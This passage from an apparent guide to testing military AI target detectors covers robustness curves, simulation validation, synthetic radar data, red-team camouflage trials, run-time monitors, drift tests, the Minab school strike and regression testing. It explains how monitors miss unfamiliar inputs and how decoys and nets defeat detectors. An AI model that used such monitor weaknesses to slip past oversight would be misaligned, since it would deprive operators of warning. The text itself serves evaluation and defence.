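MIT Lincoln Laboratory's 2021 advice to Pentagon evaluators is more practical: change the test data deliberately and see how quickly performance falls. The laboratory distinguishes uncertainty about small changes to individual inputs, such as blur, noise or an opponent's manipulation (sample uncertainty), from uncertainty about changes in the whole population of inputs, such as a new sensor or threat (distribution uncertainty).

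For both kinds of change, evaluators draw a robustness curve, which plots the error rate against the size of the change. The size might be an angle of rotation for a single image, or a statistical distance between two datasets. The laboratory prefers a model whose errors rise slowly, even if it makes slightly more errors on the original test set. It wants results for random changes and for the worst changes that a search can find. Where possible, evaluators should also alter the real scene, because changes in pixel values are hard to relate to real-world events.

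Shaya's radar experiments provide such a curve, with accuracy falling as the gap in viewing angle grew. Evaluators could compare the invented detector's accuracy on bare ground, frost and patchy snow, but extending the curve to full snow cover would still be an assumption. The detector might work in patchy snow because dark ground is still visible around the hull, then fail abruptly when snow covers that ground.

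The laboratory lets evaluators set a more lenient accuracy requirement for data far from what the designers expected. That makes sense for comparing models, but passing a lenient test would not show that the detector meets its written claim of 90 percent in snow.

### Choosing an estimator

Testers should use an estimator only where they can check its assumption in the field. Some checks take more work than others, and most need at least a few labelled images.

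| Method | Check in the field |
|---|---|
| Reweighting | Confirm that every field condition appears in the test data, then label some images to see whether the rate within each condition has held |
| Agreement between models | See whether agreement follows a line, then label a sample from each important subgroup |
| Confidence threshold | Label a random sample and compare the number of errors with the number of images below the threshold |
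| Known target proportions | Count vehicles using a source independent of the detector |
| Conformal prediction | Label a new sample of vehicles and count how many fall below the threshold |

The random samples must include images that the detector did not flag, or they will contain none of its misses. If the command cannot make the check, it should report the assumption-free range. It can also reduce *q* by using a monitor to recognise untested conditions and keeping the detector out of them. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares three open-source tools for this purpose and finds trade-offs between detection and speed.

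Before its first northern winter, the invented command has no snow images, so it cannot check any of these assumptions for snow. It can only put the overall detection rate between 72 and 92 percent. A few real trials would narrow that range. If the detector found the vehicle on ten out of ten independent passes over representative snowy ground, the testers could claim with 95 percent confidence that it finds at least 74 percent of vehicles there. If the snow-free rate of 90 percent is taken as exact, the bottom of the overall range would then rise from 72 to about 87 percent. With eight detections in ten, it would rise to about 82 percent.

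## Using simulation, synthetic data and live trials to fill gaps

Live passes are the only direct evidence of how the hypothetical detector performs in snow, but the northern command can fly only a few. A simulator can produce thousands of snow images overnight, but nobody knows at first whether they resemble real snow. It makes sense to simulate a wide range of conditions first, find those in which the detector's performance changes, and fly most of the live trials there, using the rest to check the simulator in other conditions.

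The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) likewise treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against using it as a replacement. The guidebook is not binding, and it excludes decision aids that take no physical action. Strictly, then, it does not cover a detector that only flags images for an analyst, though its advice on simulation still applies to one.

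### For and against generated data

According to UNIDIR's *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 primer by Harry Deng, defence organisations are turning to synthetic data because real data have repeatedly been too scarce, too poor in quality or too uniform. The case for synthetic data is strongest for rare or dangerous scenes. For example, a programmer can remove the turret from a computer model of a tank and render the wreck from every angle, so no real tanks have to be destroyed for photographs. The labels are also accurate because the software placed each vehicle and can mark even the frosted ones that human annotators overlook. UNIDIR (2025) adds that synthetic data can make sensitive datasets easier to use and share.

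The argument against synthetic data is that a generated scene contains only what its makers thought to include. If programmers simulate snow as an even white surface and leave every tank's hull clean, a detector trained on their images may learn to find dark tanks on white ground. It would then do well on further images from the same software. An image generator trained mostly on desert photographs has a related problem, because its training data include few examples of armour in snow. UNIDIR's 2025 report cautions that synthetic data are no cure-all and can worsen many of the problems they are supposed to solve.

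### Simulating first

In the invented example, the data audit found 24 combinations of terrain, viewing angle and camouflage with no snow images. The testers simulate 1,000 snow images of each. In 20 of the combinations, the detector finds 98 percent of the simulated vehicles. In the four that combine a camouflage net with a shallow viewing angle, it finds 80 percent. The average across all 24 combinations is 95 percent.

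This gives the testers a weak point to investigate, but their first live passes should still cover all 24 combinations in the proportions that the simulator used. If they flew every pass over netted vehicles at shallow angles and the detector found 15 vehicles in 20 passes, the result would agree well enough with the predicted 80 percent, but they would learn nothing about whether the 98 percent was right.

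If the prediction holds up, the testers can use it to allocate the remaining passes. To estimate the overall rate in snow as precisely as possible, they should make the number of passes in each group of conditions proportional to the group's share of cases times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the expected detection rate. The four hard combinations make up a sixth of the cases but get about 36 percent of the passes under this rule. The guidebook also suggests weighing how much each possible live test would improve the decision about the system against the test's cost, which rules out passes that could not change the decision.

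### Validating a simulator for a stated purpose

Validation means establishing that a simulator is accurate enough for a particular use. A simulator may be accurate enough to rank viewing angles from easy to hard but not to predict a detection rate. Testers therefore start by writing down the question they want the simulator to answer, the measure they will use and the largest error they can accept. They record the simulator's prediction, then fly live passes under the simulated conditions and compare the results with the prediction.

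Suppose the testers of the hypothetical detector choose 20 live snow passes at random from the 24 combinations. The simulator predicts 95 percent detection, but the detector finds the vehicle on 15 passes, or 75 percent. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 91 percent, which excludes the prediction. If the simulator were right, a result this poor would occur about once in 400 such tests. The testers therefore reject the prediction and cannot use the simulated snow results to support the claim.

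The live passes are still useful because, if the snow-free rate is exactly 90 percent, they narrow the possible range of the overall rate from 72–92 percent to about 82–90 percent. However, they do not establish the 90 percent rate in snow that the written claim requires.

Agreement with such a check is only weak evidence that a prediction is accurate. With 17 detections, the interval would have been about 62 to 97 percent, which would still have been consistent with the prediction. If the true rate were 85 percent, a simulator's prediction of 95 percent would be consistent with the results of a 20-pass check about two times in three. If the testers had decided beforehand that the simulator must be within five percentage points of the true rate, even 95 detections in 100 passes would not quite show that it was, because the interval would be about 89 to 98 percent.

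After a failed check, the developers will want to adjust the simulated snow until the simulator reproduces the 15 detections in 20 live passes. That is a reasonable way to improve the simulator, but the command can then no longer use those passes to validate it and has to fly new ones.

The guidebook also favours simulators that the government owns, because a developer's simulator may reflect the developer's goals. It recommends running the system's actual software inside the simulation where practical, which may require the buyer to negotiate access in the contract. It advises testers to compare the spread of the results as well as the average, analyse live and simulated data together to find where they diverge, and update the models as the system and its surroundings change. This advice is sound, but it fits poorly with the guidebook's statement that simulation offers "a solution to address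 all operational conditions and edge cases". The same chapter warns that simulations may not represent real-world complexity and that people may rely on them too much.

### Radar networks trained on simulated vehicles

Radar target recognition has the best public evidence on how far synthetic images can replace real ones. The Air Force Research Laboratory built a dataset called SAMPLE by pairing measured radar images of ten military vehicles, taken from the MSTAR collection, with synthetic images of the same vehicles at the same angles. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, the laboratory used photographs from the original trials to position the hatches and equipment on its computer models correctly. The radar's wavelength is only about 3 centimetres, so small parts affect the echo. The simulated scenes still had flat, empty ground and vehicles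 without dents or dirt. A network trained only on the synthetic images did far worse on measured images than networks trained on measured ones.

Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) studied the hardest version of the problem, in which all the training images are synthetic and all the test images are measured. An ordinary network was right 64 percent of the time. Adding noise and using other techniques to reduce memorisation of the training images raised accuracy to 91 percent, and averaging several networks raised it to almost 95 percent.

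Much of that success depended on how closely the pairs matched. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) point out in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* that SAMPLE's makers had shifted each measured image so that the vehicle sat exactly where it did in the synthetic partner. Nobody could do this in the field without already knowing which vehicle was in the image. When Camus and colleagues undid the shift and added other variants of the T-72 tank and the BMP-2, the best accuracy fell from 91 to 49 percent, or to 66 percent if the training images were shifted at random.

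They then made a more difficult synthetic dataset with MOCEM, a simulator that the French company Scalian develops for the defence ministry. They used vehicle models from the internet, which contained errors. The bulldozer was 25 centimetres too wide, and the turret of the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun pointed the wrong way. To compensate, they randomly varied the background, noise, resolution and vehicle position during training, and altered each image slightly in the way that would most increase the network's error. Accuracy on measured MSTAR images was 75 percent, compared with 54 percent for the best of the earlier techniques.

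Later work has raised that figure. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compared MOCEM with Salsa, a newer simulator that traces rays as they bounce off the vehicle. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) also varied the simulated ground.

| Synthetic training images | Measured test images | Accuracy |
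|---|---|---:|
| SAMPLE, ordinary training | SAMPLE, aligned | 64% |
| SAMPLE, best single network | SAMPLE, aligned | 91% |
| SAMPLE, best single network | SAMPLE, not aligned, more variants | 49% |
| The same, with random shifts in training | SAMPLE, not aligned, more variants | 66% |
| MOCEM, 2022 | MSTAR | 75% |
| MOCEM, 2025 | MSTAR | 81% |
| Salsa, 2025 | MSTAR | 86% |
| MOCEM and Salsa together, 2025 | MSTAR | 88% |
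| Salsa with nine kinds of ground, 2026 | MSTAR | 87% |

The SAMPLE and MSTAR rows are not directly comparable because the vehicles and angles differ. Accuracy has improved within the MSTAR rows, but the gains seem to be slowing, and the networks still misidentify about one vehicle in eight. In the 2025 tests, they classified a fifth of the T-72 images as the similar T-62. That error might not matter to the hypothetical command, which only wants to know whether armour is present.

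Measured data can also be unrepresentative. In the 2022 study, a network trained on real images of one T-72 variant identified that variant 93 percent of the time, but other variants only 72 percent of the time. The network trained on synthetic images scored 77 percent on T-72s. This comparison doesn't establish that synthetic images are superior, because it covers only two vehicle types and the synthetic images were used with a better training method. It does suggest that a few real images of one tank are a narrow basis for recognising a whole class.

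More detail in the simulation helped only up to a point. Salsa took about seven hours to produce 21,600 images at its finest setting. A setting with a hundredth as many rays took seven minutes, and the networks trained on its images were just as accurate. With still coarser simulation, accuracy eventually fell to 42 percent. Including echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground mattered more than fine detail. Accuracy was 78 percent without these echoes, 79 percent with them on perfectly flat ground, and 86 percent with them on the best rough ground.

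The detector's simulated snow could have a similar omission, such as the light that snow reflects onto the underside of a hull. People may miss it when they look at the images. In the 2025 paper, the simulated radar images were hard to tell from measured ones by eye, yet networks trained on images from two simulators that used the same vehicle models scored almost 6 points apart.

### When one simulator supplies both training and test data

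A developer who has no real images may test a detector on synthetic ones. If the same simulator produced the training images, the test is circular, because the simulator's errors appear in both sets. A network can learn to rely on those errors and score highly because of them.

In the 2026 radar study, networks were 87 percent accurate on measured images but averaged 94 percent on new images from Salsa with ground surfaces and angles not used in training. The simulated test therefore found only about half as many errors. It was too optimistic even though Camus and colleagues had altered the simulated test images to imitate the gap between simulation and reality. The developers would not have noticed trouble during training either, since in the 2022 experiments training appeared to go well even for networks that later scored 20 percent on measured images.

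Testing with a second simulator, built on different principles, is less circular. If a detector trained on images from one simulator does much worse on images from the other, it has probably learned something specific to the first. Similar performance on both is weaker evidence, because both simulators could be wrong in the same way. MOCEM and Salsa, for example, share their basic physical approximations, and in the 2025 study they also shared vehicle models.

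The final test has to use measured images, and the people who tune the simulator should not see them. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey, concludes that high reported accuracies often reflect tuning to one dataset. All three studies by Camus and colleagues test simulators that Scalian itself develops, mostly on a public dataset that the company knows well. Their 2025 paper partly addresses this concern by reporting similar results from a single-blind study with different vehicles and a different radar. The team that made the synthetic data and trained the networks for that study never saw the test images.

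Camus and colleagues also conclude that real measurements are more useful for adjusting a simulator or validating a network than for training. If so, a command with 40 real snow images would do better to use, say, 20 to correct the simulated snow and keep the other 20 for testing than to add all 40 to the training data.

### From simulator to aircraft and back

The best-known programme to move repeatedly between simulation and live trials uses the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that software can fly it. In August 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator contest run by DARPA. Agents from four developers first flew the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results, which the programme manager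 said were to be expected. DARPA did not say how large the differences were.

The flights were useful because the developers could revise the agent quickly. They trained it in simulation, flew it, and corrected it with the flight data. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said they could fly the new version within hours. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The team also increased the danger in steps. The early flights were against simulated opponents, and when the X-62A met a crewed F-16, it practised defensive manoeuvres before flying nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots were aboard to switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights.

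That record is good evidence that the method is workable, but only weak evidence of reliability. The software changed throughout the 21 flights. Even if one version had flown them all without a failure, this would support a reliability of only about 87 percent per flight at 95 percent confidence. The programme has since moved to new tasks. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, using an infrared sensor to find the target. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet.

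The guidebook recommends such stand-ins, which it calls surrogate platforms. It describes testing that moves from simulated physics to small drones, then to aircraft such as the X-62A, and finally to the operational system. It notes that results from a surrogate may not carry over to the final platform. For the invented detector, an early surrogate could be a cheap drone with the same camera.

The testers could also mix real and simulated elements, as the X-62A team did with its simulated opponents, by inserting rendered tanks into real photographs of northern snowfields. This would replace the doubtful simulated ground with real ground, without requiring a tank at the site. But the images would still lack interactions between the vehicle and the snow, such as drifts against the hull and fresh tracks behind it. In the radar experiments, leaving out such an interaction lowered accuracy by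 about 8 points.

### Red teams with nets and decoys

A red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to defeat the system, should run some of the live trials. The guidebook recommends adversarial testing with many kinds of attack, repeated as testers learn more about the system, and further red-team trials after fielding. For the hypothetical detector, the team could take a copy of the software, try hundreds of net patterns, paint schemes and decoys in simulation, and build the few that work best. Since the simulated snow has failed its check, the team should also build some that experienced tank crews suggest, regardless of what the simulator predicts.

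The worst result may be due to chance. Suppose the red team tries five nets, with ten passes each, against a detector that finds 90 percent of vehicles, and none of the nets has any effect. There is still about a 30 percent chance that at least one net will appear to cut detection to 70 percent or less. The testers should fly new passes with the net that seemed most effective before concluding that it works.

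They should also keep red-team results out of the average detection rate. The red team chose its conditions because they were difficult, so the results show how badly the detector can do against a capable opponent but give little indication of how often it will face one. The written claim does not cover decoys, so a wooden tank that fools the detector does not refute the claim. The analysts should still take part in the decoy trials, since a decoy may fool them too.

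A red team that fails to defeat the detector has shown only that the methods it tried don't work. The guidebook acknowledges that assumptions about an adversary may not match the real threat. Photographs and captured samples of the enemy's nets would give the team better material than its own guesses. When a new pattern appears at the front, the existing evidence expires under the terms of the claim, and the red team can copy the new pattern.

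## Detecting in use that conditions have changed

The written claim for the hypothetical detector expires when the enemy adopts new camouflage, but this expiry is useful only if someone notices the change. A run-time monitor can help detect it. The monitor checks a system's inputs or behaviour during use and, if it finds a problem, either warns the operator or switches to a fallback.

A command has to watch for three kinds of change. A single image may be unlike anything in the tests, such as the first picture of a tank without its turret. The stream of images may also drift, meaning that it changes over weeks, for example as snow settles, even if no single image looks odd. Maps, target lists and other records that people use alongside a model may also go out of date, even though the model and its images have not changed. A check designed for one of these changes will usually miss the others.

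### How a monitor recognises unfamiliar images

The simplest monitor flags any image for which the model's own confidence score is low. It fails when the model gives a high score to an image unlike any in its training data, as Simpson's targeting program did.

A typical classifier can be highly confident about an unfamiliar image because of how it calculates confidence. The network reduces the image to a list of numbers, called features, and adds them up using learned weights to get a total *z*. Its confidence that the image shows a vehicle is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). If *z* is 2, the confidence is 88 percent. If an unfamiliar image produces features of the same kind but twice as strong, *z* is 4 and the confidence is 98 percent, and if they are four times as strong it is 99.97 percent. Training adjusts the network to put examples on the right side of the boundary between vehicles and empty ground,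 but does not make it less confident far from all the examples. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that, for a very common type of network, scaling up almost any input far enough drives confidence towards 100 percent. A drone would not meet this extreme, because camera images have a maximum brightness, but the theorem means that high confidence cannot be treated as a sign that an image is familiar.

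A second method measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Testers compute the training images' average feature list μ and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. For a new image with features *f*, the squared distance is (*f* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*f* − μ), which gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that normally varies little. Testers then choose a cut-off that, say, 5 percent of held-out snow-free images exceed, and the monitor flags any image whose distance is greater.

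This method depends on which features the network kept. A network that learned to recognise tanks by their hulls may have discarded everything about turrets, in which case the monitor would not flag a tank without one. Distance also predicts error poorly, as the Californian satellite images showed.

Developers can instead train several networks from different random starting settings, called an ensemble, and flag images on which the networks disagree. Disagreement is common where the training data had few similar examples. But the networks all learned from the same desert pictures, so they may make the same mistake. Running five networks also takes about five times the computing power of running one, which a small drone may not have.

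OpenOOD v1.5 (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many methods on the same sets of images and found that none was best on all of them. The methods did much better on obviously unfamiliar images than on new classes resembling familiar ones. They also had difficulty distinguishing a new kind of object from a familiar object in a new style. For the invented detector, this suggests that a monitor would detect a whiteout more easily than a new net over a familiar tank, although the net may be more dangerous.

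Detection also has a theoretical limit. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that no method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone. One obstacle is the decoy that looks exactly like a tank, which also defeats estimates of accuracy. Fang and colleagues also showed that detection can be learned under certain conditions that restrict what the unfamiliar inputs may be. Testers should therefore list the changes a monitor is supposed to catch, and measure how often it catches each.

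### What a monitor would do for the invented detector

Suppose testers add a monitor to the hypothetical detector, and it flags 80 percent of snow images and 5 percent of others. Flagged images go to an analyst, who searches them without the detector's help. If a fifth of images show snow, the monitor divides every 1,000 images that contain a vehicle as follows.

| Images with a vehicle (invented figures) | Sent to the analyst | Left to the detector |
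|---|---:|---:|
| Snow | 160 | 40 |
| No snow | 40 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

Snow now makes up 5 percent of the images the detector handles, down from 20 percent. The detector finds 90 percent of vehicles in tested conditions and an unknown share in snow. Its overall detection rate therefore lies between 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 percent and 85.5 + 5 = 90.5 percent. Without the monitor, the range was 72 to 92 percent.

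The calculation assumes that, in tested conditions, the monitor is no more likely to flag an image that the detector gets right than one it gets wrong. This may be false. A distance-based monitor might flag close-up views because the training data contained few of them, yet vehicles are easiest to find in close-ups. In the worst case, the detector would have found the vehicle in all 40 of the snow-free images that the monitor removed. It would then find 680 of the remaining 760, and the range would be 85 to 90 percent. In the best case, it would have missed all 40, and the range would be 90 to 95 percent. The assumption matters little here because the monitor flags so few snow-free images. If it flagged 30 percent of them, the bottom of the range would be 84 percent under the assumption and 80 percent in the worst case.

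The 80 percent figure is a bigger worry. Testers can set the 5 percent in advance using snow-free images they already have, but they need snow images to measure the 80 percent. They would probably use pictures of empty snowfields, which are easier to get than pictures of tanks in snow. If a dark hull makes a snowy scene look more familiar to the monitor, it might flag only half of the snow images that contain vehicles. The range would then be about 80 to 91 percent.

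The narrower range also covers only the images left to the detector. If analysts working unaided find 80 percent of the vehicles in the images sent to them, the detector and analysts together find between 84.4 and 88.4 percent. Analysts would also have to search 2,000 of 10,000 images from the quiet sector unaided, which would take 11 hours even at 20 seconds each, the time allowed earlier for checking a flag.

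### A drift test, step by step

One flagged image is weak evidence that conditions have changed, since the monitor also flags 5 percent of snow-free images. A lasting rise in the flagged share is better evidence. The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running score of such evidence.

The testers of the invented detector take one image at random from each sortie, because images from the same sortie are too alike to count separately. The monitor flags 5 percent of these images in autumn and will flag 20 percent once a fifth of sorties meet snow. A flag is four times as likely after the change as before it, and an unflagged image is 0.84 times as likely (80 percent against 95). The natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.39 and −0.17, which are in a ratio of roughly 8 to −1. So the testers add 8 points for each flag, subtract 1 for each unflagged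 image, and never let the score fall below zero. Without that floor, the score would fall far below zero over a long autumn and could hide the arrival of snow. The testers raise an alarm when the score reaches 24.

Suppose the score is zero and the monitor flags an image, raising the score to 8. Three unflagged images lower it to 5. Another flag raises it to 13, two unflagged images lower it to 11, and two more flags raise it to 27, which sets off the alarm.

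If nothing has changed, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 1,080 sorties, or once or twice in a six-month winter at ten sorties a day. If snow arrives while the score is zero, the alarm comes after an average of 27 sorties, or a little under three days. A smaller change takes longer to detect. If the flagged share rises only to 10 percent, the average delay is about 120 sorties, or 12 days. A higher alarm level would reduce false alarms but lengthen both delays.

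A statistical test is more useful for changes that crews might not notice, such as an ageing camera or a gradual change in how the enemy parks its vehicles, than for obvious ones such as snow. An alarm shows only that the images have changed, and the detector may still be working well. The detector may also get worse without an alarm if neither it nor the monitor can distinguish the enemy's decoys from tanks.

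The command needs true labels to find out whether errors have increased, but in combat these come late or not at all. Analysts check the images that the detector flags, so they learn about false alarms fairly quickly unless they simply accept its output. But when the detector overlooks a tank, the tank drives away and nobody records an error.

To remedy this, analysts can search a random sample of unflagged images, but this can take a great deal of work. In the quiet sector, about one unflagged image in 940 contains a vehicle if the detector is performing as claimed. To find ten misses, analysts would have to search about 9,400 images, which would take 52 hours at 20 seconds each. In the busy sector, they would need to search only about 390 images, which would take two hours. Commands could save time by searching more of the images that the monitor marks as unusual, as long as they correct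 for this when estimating the error rate. Where vehicles are rare, though, a fall in the detection rate may go unmeasured for weeks.

### Run-time assurance and the missing fallback

Aircraft engineers have a stronger method called run-time assurance. A complicated controller, which may contain learned software, flies the aircraft. A simple monitor checks whether the aircraft is nearing a set limit, and if it is, a simple backup controller takes over. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup. The standards body ASTM International describes the method in F3269.

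The limit must leave the backup enough room to work. If an aircraft is descending at 50 metres a second and the backup takes four seconds to level it out at a steady rate, the aircraft loses 100 metres. The system must therefore switch to the backup more than 100 metres above the ground, with a margin for errors in measuring height and speed.

The US Air Force's F-16s have had a system of this kind since 2014, although it guards against pilot error rather than software error. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. Just before this manoeuvre would be too late to clear the ground, the system performs it and then returns control to the pilot.

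Target recognition seldom has a limit as clear as one on an aircraft's height, which the aircraft can measure. No instrument measures whether a shape in the snow is a tank, so the monitor has to infer this from the same image as the detector, with much the same weaknesses. Testers can choose a cut-off for how far an image may be from the training images, but any cut-off is a statistical compromise, and crossing it does not mean that an error is about to occur.

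The fallback is also less safe. The invented detector falls back on an analyst, who may be tired or overloaded and may find snow just as difficult. A weapon that recognises its own targets can hold fire, which protects civilians, but if its job is to stop an incoming missile, holding fire may let the missile kill the people it defends.

Simple, verified software can enforce some targeting limits, such as keeping a weapon inside a permitted area or preventing it from striking coordinates on a no-strike list. However, such software can work perfectly and still permit an attack on a school that is missing from the list. The F-16 system similarly depends on its stored map, so a mast that is not on the map will not trigger a recovery.

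### Out-of-date records and the strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, named at least 157 people who died, including 123 children. Weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that, among the countries fighting, only the United States is known to have. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. News organisations that Airwars cites found from satellite images that a wall had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had been visible online for years and that its playground markings could be seen from above.

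The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but described the site as an active Revolutionary Guard base. The physical evidence and Cooper's testimony make an American strike very likely. The causes are less certain, because the Pentagon has not released its investigation and most accounts of it come from unnamed officials.

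Those accounts largely agree about the records. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that, according to a preliminary inquiry, Central Command officers had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on other countries. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's systems did not share information properly.

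More seriously, sources cited in Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* allege that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The software for developing targets displayed these warnings itself, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relays CNN's reporting. If these accounts are right, the software detected the stale data, but the people who received the warnings did not act on them. No published official finding confirms the allegation.

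AI's part is harder to establish. Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude as one component of the Maven Smart System (Defense One, 2026). The New York Times reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, and that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who blame people. It points out that reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare old and new satellite images would have had little reason to doubt the target.

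In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unreleased review listed overreliance on AI as one contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) relays this report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that overstates what the officials said. Their view differs somewhat from Semafor's account but is compatible with it, since relying too much on software is a human error. It remains unclear whether Maven or Claude recommended this building or only processed a record that officers had already selected.

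A monitor for unfamiliar images or a drift test probably would not have helped at Minab. The building would not have looked strange to a vision model, and one wrong record does not change the statistics of thousands of images. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that testing once and deploying forever no longer works because generative models constantly change. Judging by Minab, this practice would be unsafe even with a model that never changed, because the records people use with it go out of date.

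A command can estimate how fast this happens by having analysts recheck a random sample of targets. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 2 percent of military buildings change use each year. About 180 of every 1,000 targets last checked ten years ago would no longer match their records, compared with about 20 of every 1,000 checked a year ago. To keep the share of outdated records below about 1 percent, analysts would have to recheck every target at least twice a year. The real rate will differ between kinds of building. Analysts can do much of this work in peacetime, since barracks and naval bases do not move.

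The date of the last check could also provide the clear limit that target recognition usually lacks. Simple software could block a fixed target from being passed on until someone has compared its record with recent images. Delaying the strike is usually a safe fallback because a fixed target such as a building will still be there later. A block would be harder to ignore than a warning, although commanders in a hurry could demand an override, and analysts under pressure could update the date without carefully checking the images.

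The changes reported so far do not go this far. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), summarising another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The system can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, and Central Command has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an outdated record stays there until a person changes it.

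## Retesting after retraining or a model update

When a monitor or drift test shows that conditions have changed, developers usually retrain the model on examples of the new conditions. Retraining can alter any of the model's parameters, so it may also change how the model performs in other conditions. A detector retrained on images of snow, for example, may find more vehicles in snow but fewer in forest. Testers therefore have to treat the retrained model as a new test article, because they obtained their earlier results on different software.

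Even retraining on the same data produces a somewhat different model. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) points out that training depends on random starting values, random ordering of the examples and the version of the software library. Test results from the earlier version still have some value, since two versions trained on mostly the same images will probably agree on most inputs. Testers can therefore concentrate on finding where they disagree.

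### A procedure for each release

Suppose the developers of the hypothetical detector retrain it in January with images from the first weeks of the northern winter. Under the written claim, the evidence expires when anyone changes the model, so the new version has no valid claim until the testers finish evaluating it.

The developers first freeze the version by storing the model file, its threshold, the software that prepares its images and the build for the drone's processor, with a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. Tests should run on the build that will fly, because developers often round a model's parameters to fit it on a small chip, and rounding can change its outputs. The developers also record what they changed and why, including every image they added, removed or relabelled. If they added snow images and also lowered the threshold, the testers know to look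 for extra false alarms everywhere, not only in snow.

The testers then run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to find what the change has broken. These should cover every condition in the claim and every previously fixed failure. A computer can score stored images in hours, so there is little reason to run only some of the tests. The testers should decide beforehand what share of the old version's detections the new version may lose. If the new version finds the vehicle in all of 299 independent images where the old one found it, they can say with 95 percent confidence that it loses fewer than one in 100 of the old version's detections.

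If the developers used stored images to diagnose the problem, the testers cannot use those same images to determine whether the retraining worked in snow. They need new passes, at least 29 without a miss under the claim's terms.

The new version should then be released in stages. In the first, called shadow running, both versions process the same live images, but analysts see only the old version's flags. The testers check the images on which the versions disagree, which takes far less work than searching every image. This check cannot reveal vehicles that both versions miss. A few drones then switch to the new version, and the rest follow after a stated number of sorties without trouble.

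The command also needs to be able to return to the old version if the new one is faulty, so crews should keep the old version on the drone and practise restoring it. But if the model was retrained because the enemy had new camouflage nets, the old version may be no safer than the faulty new one, and the fallback is an analyst who searches the images without the model. Finally, the testers set a new expiry date for the test evidence.

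### Comparing two versions on the same images

The most efficient regression test is to run both versions on the same images and count the disagreements. For example, testers could use 1,000 images that show a vehicle.

| Vehicle images (invented figures) | New version finds it | New version misses it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old version finds it | 875 | 25 |
| Old version misses it | 40 | 60 |

The new version corrects 40 old misses and creates 25 new ones, so the detection rate rises from 90 to 91.5 percent. The 935 images on which the versions agree contain no information about which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 65 disagreements would be as likely to go one way as the other. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

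(40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 3.46.

If the two versions were equally good, a statistic this large would occur about 6 percent of the time (8 percent by an exact calculation), so the improvement is not statistically clear. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 3.1. If the testers had scored each version on its own set of 1,000 images, the interval would have been wider, from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 4.0, because one set might have contained easier vehicles.

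A command could reasonably release a version with these totals, but it should look at the 25 new misses first, because they may be concentrated in one type of vehicle, and an enemy who noticed would send that type first. Suppose 50 of the images show one type of infantry fighting vehicle, and the old version found 45 of them. If 20 of the new misses are of this type and none of the repairs are, its detection rate has fallen from 90 to 50 percent, while the rate for all other vehicles has risen from 90 to about 94 percent.

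Chance would almost never produce 20 disagreements in the same direction, even when the testers have checked about two dozen types. They should still check whether the 20 images come from separate flights. If all of them show one vehicle on one afternoon, they count as little more than a single miss, and the testers need new passes over other vehicles of that type before they attribute the misses to the model.

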